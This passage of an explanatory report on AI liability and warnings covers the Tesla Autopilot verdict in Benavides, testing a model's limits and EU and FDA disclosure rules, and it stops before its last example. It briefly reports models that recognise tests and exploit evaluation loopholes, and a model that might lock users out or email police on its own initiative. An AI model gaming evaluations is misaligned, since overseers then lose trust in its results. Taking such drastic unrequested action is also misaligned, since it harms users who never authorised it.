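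Tesla also pointed to one audible alert and four visual ones that it said McGee received in the last 75 seconds of the drive. The pretrial evidence showed fewer. About 66 seconds before the crash, a visual alert warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake, because he was overriding its speed limit. Another appeared when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. The first alert disclosed an important limit in time for McGee to act. The second could do little for him because it was visual, he was looking for his phone, and he had less than two seconds to react.

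### A clear manual and five factors

The manual did warn that the cruise control could not detect all objects and might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. It added that relying on the feature to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. This wording identifies a condition, a failure and a harm, as a warning about a known failure should.

Bloom found that the manual's warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". In Florida, a judge can approve a warning that meets this description without sending the question to a jury. But Bloom expressly did not decide whether the manual's wording was adequate, because a warning can also be defective because of where it appears or how the manufacturer conveys it. The plaintiffs said the manual was available only in electronic form. Cummings testified that it was difficult to access on the touchscreen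 and that Tesla could not ensure drivers received the information in it.

Bloom took five factors for judging adequacy from *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr & Co.* (1992), an earlier decision of the same court:

- how dangerous the product is
- the form in which people use it
- the intensity and form of the warnings
- the burden that a requirement to warn would impose
- how likely the warning is to reach the people who will foreseeably use the product

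The factors have no fixed weights, and Bloom did not go through them one by one. Her reasoning about the manual rests mainly on the last factor, but the others are also relevant to Autopilot. A car can kill people inside and outside it, which calls for a strong warning. Drivers use Autopilot while the car is moving, when they cannot safely read a manual. The messages they saw every day lacked the intensity of the manual's warnings.

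The burden is harder to assess. Tesla could have added a sentence about injury or death to an existing message at little cost. But the manual already contained several pages of warnings, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that adding more would make such material even harder for consumers to understand. If the burden includes the attention that warnings demand from users, this factor may favour a few prominent warnings over a complete list.

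The same factors would count against the skin-spot app's developer if it mentioned children only in a long PDF. A missed melanoma can be fatal, parents use the app on a phone, and the developer could easily add a sentence beside the result.

### When the user never read the warning

A plaintiff must also prove that the inadequate warning caused the injury. In Florida, someone who did not read a warning usually cannot win a claim that its wording was inadequate. A state appeals court applied this rule in *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), reasoning that better wording makes no difference to someone who never looks at the label. McGee admitted that he knew the car had a manual and had never read it. This would ordinarily have defeated any claim based on the manual.

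Florida courts make an exception when the fault in the warning is what kept the user from reading it. In *Stanley*, a fire broke out after Spanish-speaking workers used linseed oil with an English label. The judge held that a court must ask why the user failed to read the warning and whether that reason matches the alleged fault. In *Thomas v. Bombardier Recreational Products* (2010), another Florida case, the manufacturer of a two-person vehicle had put a warning where only the driver could easily see it. A passenger who missed the warning could still sue.

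Bloom applied the exception to McGee. If Tesla had made the manual hard to reach, a jury could find Tesla responsible for his failure to read it. She therefore denied summary judgment on the failure-to-warn claim.

The exception fits McGee less well than it fits the workers in *Stanley*, who could not read the label. Tesla says that the manual was available at the touch of a button and that McGee testified he had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either. If so, he probably would not have read a printed manual for this one. McGee also testified that he would probably still have expected the car to stop after reading the manual's warnings. The plaintiffs used this as evidence that the wording was inadequate, but it also suggests that no manual would have changed what he did.

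The plaintiffs had a better argument about the screen messages, because the car displayed them whenever McGee used Autosteer. The rule on unread warnings does not defeat a claim about a message that a driver has seen. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a jury that a message about injury or death would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. Tesla argued that there was no evidence any particular warning would have affected him.

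### The heeding presumption

Courts often cannot know what someone would have done if warned, so some states help plaintiffs with a heeding presumption. The court assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. The idea comes from comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, which lets a seller that has given a warning assume people will read and heed it. Courts that adopt the presumption make the same assumption about the user when the seller gave no adequate warning.

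New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted the presumption in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), an asbestos case. The court reasoned that the presumption would encourage manufacturers to warn and would spare juries from relying on speculative and self-serving testimony about what a plaintiff would have done. It did not base its decision on evidence that people usually obey warnings.

Montana's Supreme Court rejected the presumption the same year in *Riley v. American Honda Motor Co.*, a case about a motorcycle crash. It observed that warnings are everywhere and that people often do not read or follow them. It also saw no good reason to relieve plaintiffs of the burden of proving causation.

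A federal court in California declined to apply the presumption in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001). A man had died by suicide after his doctor prescribed the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow claimed that Pfizer should have warned of the risk. The doctor had not read Pfizer's existing warnings before prescribing it, and the court ruled for the company because there was no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. OpenAI could make a similar argument in the California suits if a user had ignored its notices about errors.

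Texas applies the presumption when a manufacturer gives no warning, but the Texas Supreme Court limited the presumption in *General Motors Corp. v. Saenz* (1993), a case about an overloaded truck. General Motors had given instructions on the maximum load, and the plaintiffs argued that the company should also have warned of the consequences of exceeding it. The court refused to presume that someone who ignored adequate instructions would have followed better ones.

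*Saenz* is a serious obstacle for a claim like the one in *Benavides*. Tesla told McGee on screen to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, and the plaintiffs complained that it did not say why. Under the Texas approach, courts would not presume that the explanation would have helped.

Bloom did not rely on a heeding presumption. In a state that has one, Tesla could still have tried to rebut it with McGee's 23 strikeouts, which suggest that he paid little attention to alerts. The plaintiffs could answer that those alerts called for attention but did not warn that the car might hit a parked vehicle. If the skin-spot app gave no warning about children, the presumption could settle causation in favour of a parent with no record of ignoring warnings.

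### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total against Tesla to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

The verdict does not establish that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury found a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. The jury had heard three theories about Autopilot's design and one about warnings, and Tesla argues that nothing shows which the jury accepted. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as agreement with the main design theories, that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable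 roads and done more to keep drivers attentive.

This uncertainty could help Tesla. Tesla argues that under the precedents of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, a general verdict cannot stand if the evidence fails to support any one of the theories the jury considered, even if it supports the others. If the appeals court agrees and finds that McGee's failure to read the manual defeats the warning claim, it could order a new trial even if the design claims were sound.

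Tesla's main factual argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, pressing the accelerator and looking for his phone on a road he knew well. Tesla says it tested the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and found that none would have avoided the collision. McGee said that nothing prevented him from avoiding it. Bloom answered before trial that an injury can have several causes, and that the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. The jury's division of fault is consistent with this, since it put most, but not all, of the blame on McGee.

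Tesla also argues that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features, because a manufacturer that offered no driver assistance would have faced no claim about it. That would be harmful if the features save lives overall. But the objection is weaker against a duty to warn than against a duty to redesign the car, because a company can usually keep a useful feature and describe its limits more clearly.

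In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when a Washington Legal Foundation notice, *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), listed the case as in litigation. In July, the foundation had asked the court to reverse the punitive damages.

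Some Florida case law supports that part of Tesla's appeal. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing the system. Punitive damages require much worse conduct than ordinary liability, so warnings can protect a company from punitive damages even if they are inadequate.

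### Two California verdicts for Tesla

Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. Justine Hsu sued after her Model S struck a median on a Los Angeles-area street in 2019 and the airbag injured her face. Like the driver on Card Sound Road, she was using Autopilot where the manual advised against it, in her case on a city street. The jury found for Tesla in April 2023. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had made clear that the car did not drive itself and the driver had to stay alert.

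The other trial concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers suffered serious injuries. In October 2023 the jury found, by nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Lee had been drinking. Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on.

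Lee's case offers little guidance on warnings because the jury decided a different question. Hsu's is more relevant, because the jurors who spoke to Reuters found it enough that Tesla had told drivers to pay attention, whereas Bloom held that such messages need to name a consequence. The two outcomes are legally consistent, since a jury may find a warning adequate even when a judge could not declare it so before trial. But they suggest that a developer with similar messages could not reliably predict the result of a case.

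The injured person's role may also matter. Hsu sued over her own use of Autopilot, so blaming the driver meant blaming the plaintiff. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had received no warning. A jury could hold McGee responsible and still compensate them.

### Where blame on an AI system goes

In *Benavides*, the jury could divide fault only between Tesla and McGee. Some jurors in an AI case may blame the system itself, but a court cannot assign it a share of the fault because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom jurors blame instead. They gave each of 199 mock jurors in the United States two of four written scenarios in which a generative AI system contributed to an unintended harm, such as the loss of business data or injury from a weight-loss plan.

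Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) initially gave the AI system some fault at least once.

Three participants in one scenario initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One of them moved the AI system's whole 15% to the deployer. Another spread it roughly in proportion to the existing shares, which left the victim with 12%, the deployer with 47% and the user with 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, which reduced the deployer's share.

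How often blame moved away from the deployer depends on the baseline. If the deployer should take on all of the system's blame, some of it went to the victim or user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim or user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

The higher figure is more relevant if the law treats the system as the deployer's product or as something like its employee, because the deployer would then be responsible for everything the system did. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this view without committing to it. The lower figure is still notable because a proportional adjustment cannot explain it.

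The participants read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear days of evidence and deliberate together. The experiment also did not vary the warnings that the user had received, so it cannot show whether a warning shifts blame from the deployer to the user. But even small shifts in blame can be expensive. Compensatory damages in *Benavides* were $129 million, so each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee rather than Tesla reduced what Tesla owed by $1.29 million.

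Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full compensatory award, minus any share for the victim's own fault, from any defendant at fault. Shifting blame from the deployer to the user would no longer reduce what the victim could collect from the deployer, as long as the deployer kept some of the fault, but shifting blame to the victim would still reduce it.

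## How to find and measure a model's limits

Courts may expect a developer to know what reasonable testing would have revealed, so the developer needs a systematic way to find its system's limits. It first lists the foreseeable uses and misuses and breaks them down by condition. It then tests each condition separately, varies the inputs slightly to see whether the answers change, and records what it did not test.

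### Listing uses and dividing them into conditions

The list should include what people will do with the product as well as what the developer intends. The developer of the skin-spot app expects adults to photograph their own spots. It can also foresee that parents will photograph their children, that some users will photograph a rash or a spot under a nail, and that someone who gets a "no concern" result may cancel a doctor's appointment. Competitors' manuals are an easy source of more entries. SkinVision, for example, already advises against photographing nails and rashes.

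The developer then divides these uses by anything that might change the error rate. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026), which describes a phone app for screening eyes, proposes testing three grades of phone, four kinds of lighting, six skin tones, three age groups, and people with and without contact lenses. Those make 432 combinations, and few developers could find enough patients for each. In practice, a developer can vary one factor at a time and then check the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as dark skin in low light. The choice of groups matters too. The youngest group in *SKINOPATHY AI* is 18 to 30, so a developer that copied the plan would learn nothing about children.

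### Testing each condition

Suppose the developer of the skin-spot app collects photographs of melanomas that a laboratory has confirmed, and counts how many the app flags. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Melanomas tested | Flagged | Plausible range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, clinic photographs | 200 | 188 (94%) | 90% to 97% |
| Adults, phone photographs | 50 | 39 (78%) | 65% to 87% |
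| Children, clinic photographs | 30 | 30 (100%) | 90% to 100% |
| Children, phone photographs | 0 | no data | unknown |
| Spots under a nail | 0 | no data | unknown |

The ranges for adults are 95% intervals, meaning that the method used to calculate them produces a range containing the true figure about 95 times in 100. The interval for phone photographs is wide because the developer had only 50 melanomas, and halving its width would take about four times as many. Still, the whole interval lies below the one for clinic photographs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could already tell users that the app misses about one melanoma in five on phone photographs, and perhaps as many as one in three.

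The developer can't yet say that the phone camera causes the extra misses, because the two groups of photographs may also show different patients. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They trained models on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifier that doctors hold against the skin, then tested them without further training on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and about a thousand dermatoscope images from Italy. Performance dropped on both sets and was lower on the smartphone photographs. The Italian result suggests that changing the patients and clinics can reduce performance even when the type of camera stays the same. The developer of the skin-spot app could separate the two causes by photographing the same spots with both cameras.

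Raumanns and colleagues also found that a developer cannot infer a model's limits from its training data alone. Their models generally did worse on older patients, even after training on equal numbers from each age group. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer. The models did best on the youngest group, but that group included everyone from birth to age 50, so the result is weak evidence of how well they work on children.

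A test can also lead to a repair. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments in which models trained on public skin datasets failed on images that the study's phone app had collected during routine consultations. Further training on local images improved the results.

The developer also needs to test harmless spots, because an app that flagged every spot would never miss a melanoma. Specificity is the share of harmless spots that the app correctly leaves unflagged. The review *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* (2025) describes a study of 1,204 pigmented spots in which SkinVision had a sensitivity of 41% to 83% and a specificity of 60% to 83%. The app labelled 27 times as many spots "high risk" as dermatologists did.

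### What zero misses in 30 cases can show

The app may still miss some childhood melanomas despite its perfect score in children. If it misses a share *p* of them, the chance that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

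With 30 cases, the miss rate could therefore be as high as about 10%. The app missed 6% of adult melanomas in clinic photographs. At the same miss rate in children, it would still catch all 30 cases about 16% of the time. The perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the app does as well on children as on adults, let alone better.

To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the developer would need 300 cases without a miss. At the rates that Refolo and colleagues give for children under 15, finding that many cases would take a population of roughly 200 million children. The developer will probably have to either release the app without that evidence or exclude children.

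The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the 30 tested. Those 30 came from clinics and included no phone photographs of children, which are what a worried parent would use. The table needs its two empty rows because a reader who saw only the tests the developer ran could easily take the 30 out of 30 as covering every photograph of a child.

### How an average hides a boundary

If the developer combines the results from the three tested groups, the app's overall detection rate is 92% (257 of 280 melanomas). None of the groups has that rate, and a family using the app can't work out from it that the rate for one group is 78%.

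The combined score also depends on which photographs the developer happened to collect. The adult tests used 200 clinic photographs and 50 phone photographs, and the app scored 91% overall. With 50 clinic photographs and 200 phone photographs, the same app would score about 81%. To predict performance in use, a developer has to weight each condition by how often it will occur, and people at home will take nearly all their photographs with phones.

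An average can also combine two kinds of error with very different consequences. *From ABCD to AI* tested three general-purpose models, all since superseded, on 50 harmless and 50 malignant skin lesions. Gemini 3 had the highest accuracy, 71%. It was right about 47 of the harmless lesions but only 24 of the malignant ones, so it missed more than half the cancers. GPT-5 also found 24 cancers, and Grok 4 found 26. All three missed the same 20 cancers, so asking a second model would often not have helped.

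A developer that tests 20 conditions may well find one that looks bad by chance, especially if it has few photographs of each. It should repeat the test on new photographs before deciding that the condition is a limit, but if the possible harm is serious, it may want to warn users in the meantime.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of an outside test contradicting a developer's figures concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

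In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight to find one case.

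Epic's result came from how it defined and dated sepsis, not from a miscalculation. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Hospitals buy such a model to catch cases their staff have not yet noticed, and Epic's test was a poor measure of that ability. A test of the skin-spot app on a clinic's files could have the same weakness, because those files include only the melanomas that somebody found.

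Later studies showed that the model's performance varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found a combined AUC of 0.65. But it also reports a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between results. A hospital could not tell from the combined figure which end of the range to expect.

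*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, reports that across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick patients. Epic could use this finding to warn hospitals with many such patients that the model may do worse there, which it could not do with the average alone.

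Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

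Even the better model had limits that its AUC did not show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The differences corresponded to each site's sepsis rate, and Wong and colleagues found no major separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity. A developer that broke down its results only by those categories would have missed the important differences between sites.

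The AUC also leaves some patients out. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had adjusted the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how it performs without adjustment. A hospital that doesn't adjust the model is using it in an untested condition.

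### Varying the input slightly

The skin-spot app caught 78% of melanomas in phone photographs. It might miss the same 11 melanomas every time, or it might miss any given melanoma in about 22% of photographs, depending on the angle or the light. In the second case, if the misses are independent, advising users to take four photographs would cut the chance of missing a melanoma in all of them to 0.22⁴, or about 0.2%. The advice would not help if the app misses the same melanomas every time. The developer can find out which is happening by photographing each spot several times.

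In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to language models at Google. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

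The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The gap was much larger for weaker models. One of them could solve nearly every family on some attempts, but passed only 18.6% of families.

The best models' errors must have been concentrated in certain families, because the models answered all four variants correctly twice in a row more often than random errors would allow. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would do so for only about 78% of families, and for fewer with more attempts. This concentration makes the errors easier to warn about. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

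The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than a random sample would be. The exam also covers only single questions and answers, not long tasks in which one early mistake can spoil the later steps.

### Why general-purpose models are the hardest case

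The first of the five steps is to list the model's uses, but nobody can complete that list for a general-purpose model. People ask the same chatbot to explain a rash, check a lease and plan a dose of medicine, often in ways the developer never considered. Even a very long list would cover only a small share of their requests.

Testers of a narrow system can also fill some gaps by judgement. If the skin-spot app works in dim light, it will probably work in moderate light. Testers can't assume that a general-purpose model that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easier one, though they could presumably assume this of a person. Bengio and colleagues call these models' abilities "jagged" because the leading systems answer expert-level science questions, yet struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. A user who has seen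 a model do something difficult therefore has a poor basis for trusting it with something simple.

Newer models still have this problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual abilities published in November, reports counting accuracy of 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rise. Before the test added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. Models with similar total scores can have different weaknesses, and a model with a higher total can be worse at a particular skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores higher overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but lower on colour perception. A company that switches its product to a model with a higher total score could therefore introduce a failure that its earlier tests had ruled out.

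The tests are also less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good results before release may not hold afterward. The skin-spot app doesn't have this problem, because it processes a photograph of a melanoma the same way whoever sends it.

A developer can sample real conversations, with users' permission, to learn which tasks are common, and test most heavily where a wrong answer could injure someone. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice make it hard for any chatbot developer to argue that it could not foresee medical questions. Some failures will still emerge only after release.

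Deployers are often in a better position because they can narrow the use. A pharmacy that offers a chatbot only for questions about doses can list the drugs it sells, the ages of its customers and the ways they misspell drug names, and then test the chatbot on each. It would need to run these tests even if the developer had published excellent results, for the same reason that Michigan could not rely on Emory's alert setting.

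## What the warning should say

The developer of the skin-spot app has to turn its test results into words a parent can use. A complete warning about an operating limit states the condition in which the system fails, how it fails, the harm that may follow and how to avoid that harm. Readers can't tell whether a warning applies to them if it leaves out the condition. If it leaves out the harm, a court may treat the message as an instruction, as Judge Bloom did with Tesla's screen messages. Regulators have begun to prescribe what developers must disclose, but their lists often lack one or more of these elements.

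### Instructions for high-risk systems in the EU

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed lists. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and many AI medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the developer must supply instructions for use that state:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
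- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- when appropriate, the system's performance on the specific groups it is meant for
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data
- measures for human oversight and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output

A developer that followed this list would have to disclose that the skin-spot app does worse on phone photographs. The item on groups covers only the people the developer intends the system to be used on, so a developer that restricts the app to adults would not have to give a figure for children under that item. But parents will foreseeably photograph their children anyway, so the item on misuse should require the developer to disclose the risk.

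A family might never see these instructions. The act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal purposes, so Article 13 protects a parent using the app at home less directly than it protects a clinic. EU medical device law fills part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks.

Article 13 also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The skin-spot app would probably fall in the second group. If the developer releases it before August 2028, Article 13 will not cover it unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025),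 a plan to simplify medical device law, would also amend the act's list of product laws, so the rules for medical apps could change again.

Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how to measure or express the accuracy they will have to disclose under Article 13.

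### What model developers tell the companies that build on their models

A pharmacy that builds a chatbot to answer questions about doses depends on what the model's developer tells it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This duty has applied since August 2025, but not to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks.

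The minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page are the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters, licence, accepted formats and information about its data. The list doesn't include error rates or known failures. A pharmacy could receive every item and still not know that the model confuses two drugs with similar names.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. In the section on use, the developer describes intended or prohibited uses in about 200 words and, in up to 300 words, the kinds of system the model can or should not be built into. That section does not require the developer to say where the model fails. The form also has a field for what the developer trained the model to optimise, but only regulators receive the answer.

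Companies can request more information, and a developer that signs the code promises to provide what they need to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days. The pharmacy might request error rates on dosing questions, broken down by the patient's age and by whether the drug's name is misspelled. But it has to know what to ask for, and the developer can withhold trade secrets. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation, so the pharmacy's customers may learn none of it.

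Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency duties.

Model developers can't test every product that someone might build. That is a fair reason for some of the vagueness in their warnings, but not for leaving out results they already have. A developer that has measured errors on medical questions could report them to every company that builds a medical product.

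### The FDA's draft on medical devices

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends that labelling describe "all known limitations" of a device and report its performance by subgroup, with confidence intervals. It suggests grouping results by factors such as age, race, disease severity, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. For the skin-spot app, grouping by equipment would separate phone photographs from clinic photographs.

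The FDA's draft also covers sparse training data, such as a dataset with only a few patients who have a rare presentation of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that presentation as a diagnosis, even if the limitation is not serious enough for a formal warning. Melanoma in children raises a similar problem.

Unlike Article 13, the FDA's draft plainly covers patients at home. If patients or caregivers will operate a device or act on its results, the FDA recommends material at a suitable reading level that explains the device's use, risks and limitations. It adds that manufacturers can use on-screen information and alerts to give people information when they need it.

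The recommendations are not binding, although existing regulations require labelling with adequate directions for use. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finalising the draft a priority for fiscal 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, after seeking views in a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor devices that use it (FDA, 2026).

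### Statements that companion chatbots must make

Some US states require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, to make specific statements. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires an operator to state clearly that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Every operator must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

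New York requires a similar notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The European Commission explains that Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI.

These statements address the real danger that a lonely or young user may treat the chatbot as a person, but they reveal very little about operating limits. "May not be suitable for some minors" does not specify which minors or what might happen to them. A parent who read it would not learn, for example, whether the chatbot's safeguards weaken during long conversations.

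The rules differ most in whether they require a developer to disclose how the system fails:

| Rule | Main readers | Condition | Failure | Harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, through expected accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Annex XII | Companies that build on a model | Intended tasks only | No | No | Technical steps only |
| FDA draft | Clinicians, patients and caregivers | Yes | Yes, by subgroup | Yes | Yes |
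| SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | "Some minors" | No | No | Take a break (minors only) |

### Model cards, system cards and chat notices

Developers were publishing limitations before these rules existed. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a standard format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance across different groups and conditions.

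One example is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card reported that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did other groups. It also ruled out using the model to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs had recorded only facial appearance. The first entry names a condition and a failure, but neither entry describes a harm, because harm depends on how someone uses the model.

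Developers of large general-purpose models now often publish a longer document, called a system card, that also covers safeguards and tests for dangerous behaviour. Three documents from 2025, all for models since overtaken by newer ones, vary widely in how much they would help a user.

In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed hallucinations and weaknesses in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. A user can't easily tell which requests involve these failures. Someone who asks whether a medicine caused a rash, for example, may not realize that this is a causal question. The entry also leaves out what harm the failures could cause and what the user should do about them.

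OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports error rates on prompts chosen to resemble real conversations, with web browsing available. Of the responses from the version that reasons before answering, 4.8% contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. These figures help a company choose between models. But each is an average over many subjects, so a patient can't learn from them how often the answers about medicines are wrong.

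Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained a nearly complete warning. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 might take drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police, if it had access to a computer's command line, was told to take initiative, and came across serious wrongdoing by those users. Anthropic explained that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions to take initiative. A developer could act on that advice, but would first have to find it in a document of more than a hundred pages.

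The notices that ordinary users see are much shorter. A familiar one in ChatGPT reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It includes a failure and an action, but not the conditions under which the failure occurs or the harm it could cause, and users have to decide which information is important. The same notice appears under a recipe and under advice about stopping a medicine. A developer with error rates for different subjects could at least change the notice when the conversation turns to medicine.

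### Three versions for the skin-spot app

The developer of the skin-spot app could begin with a generic disclaimer:

> This app uses AI and can make mistakes. It is not a substitute for a doctor.

A general warning that the app can make mistakes takes up little space and may help the developer argue that users knew about errors. But a family that receives a "no concern" result still doesn't know how common mistakes are, or whether the app is more likely to raise a false alarm or miss a cancer.

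The second version is a bare instruction:

> Use this app only on adults. Photograph the spot in daylight. Do not photograph spots under a nail.

The warning identifies some conditions and what to do about them. A parent could follow it without knowing why, but one who thinks the age limit is a legal formality has little reason to obey it. An adult who follows every step will not learn that the app misses many melanomas in phone photographs even when used as directed.

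The third version uses the developer's test figures:

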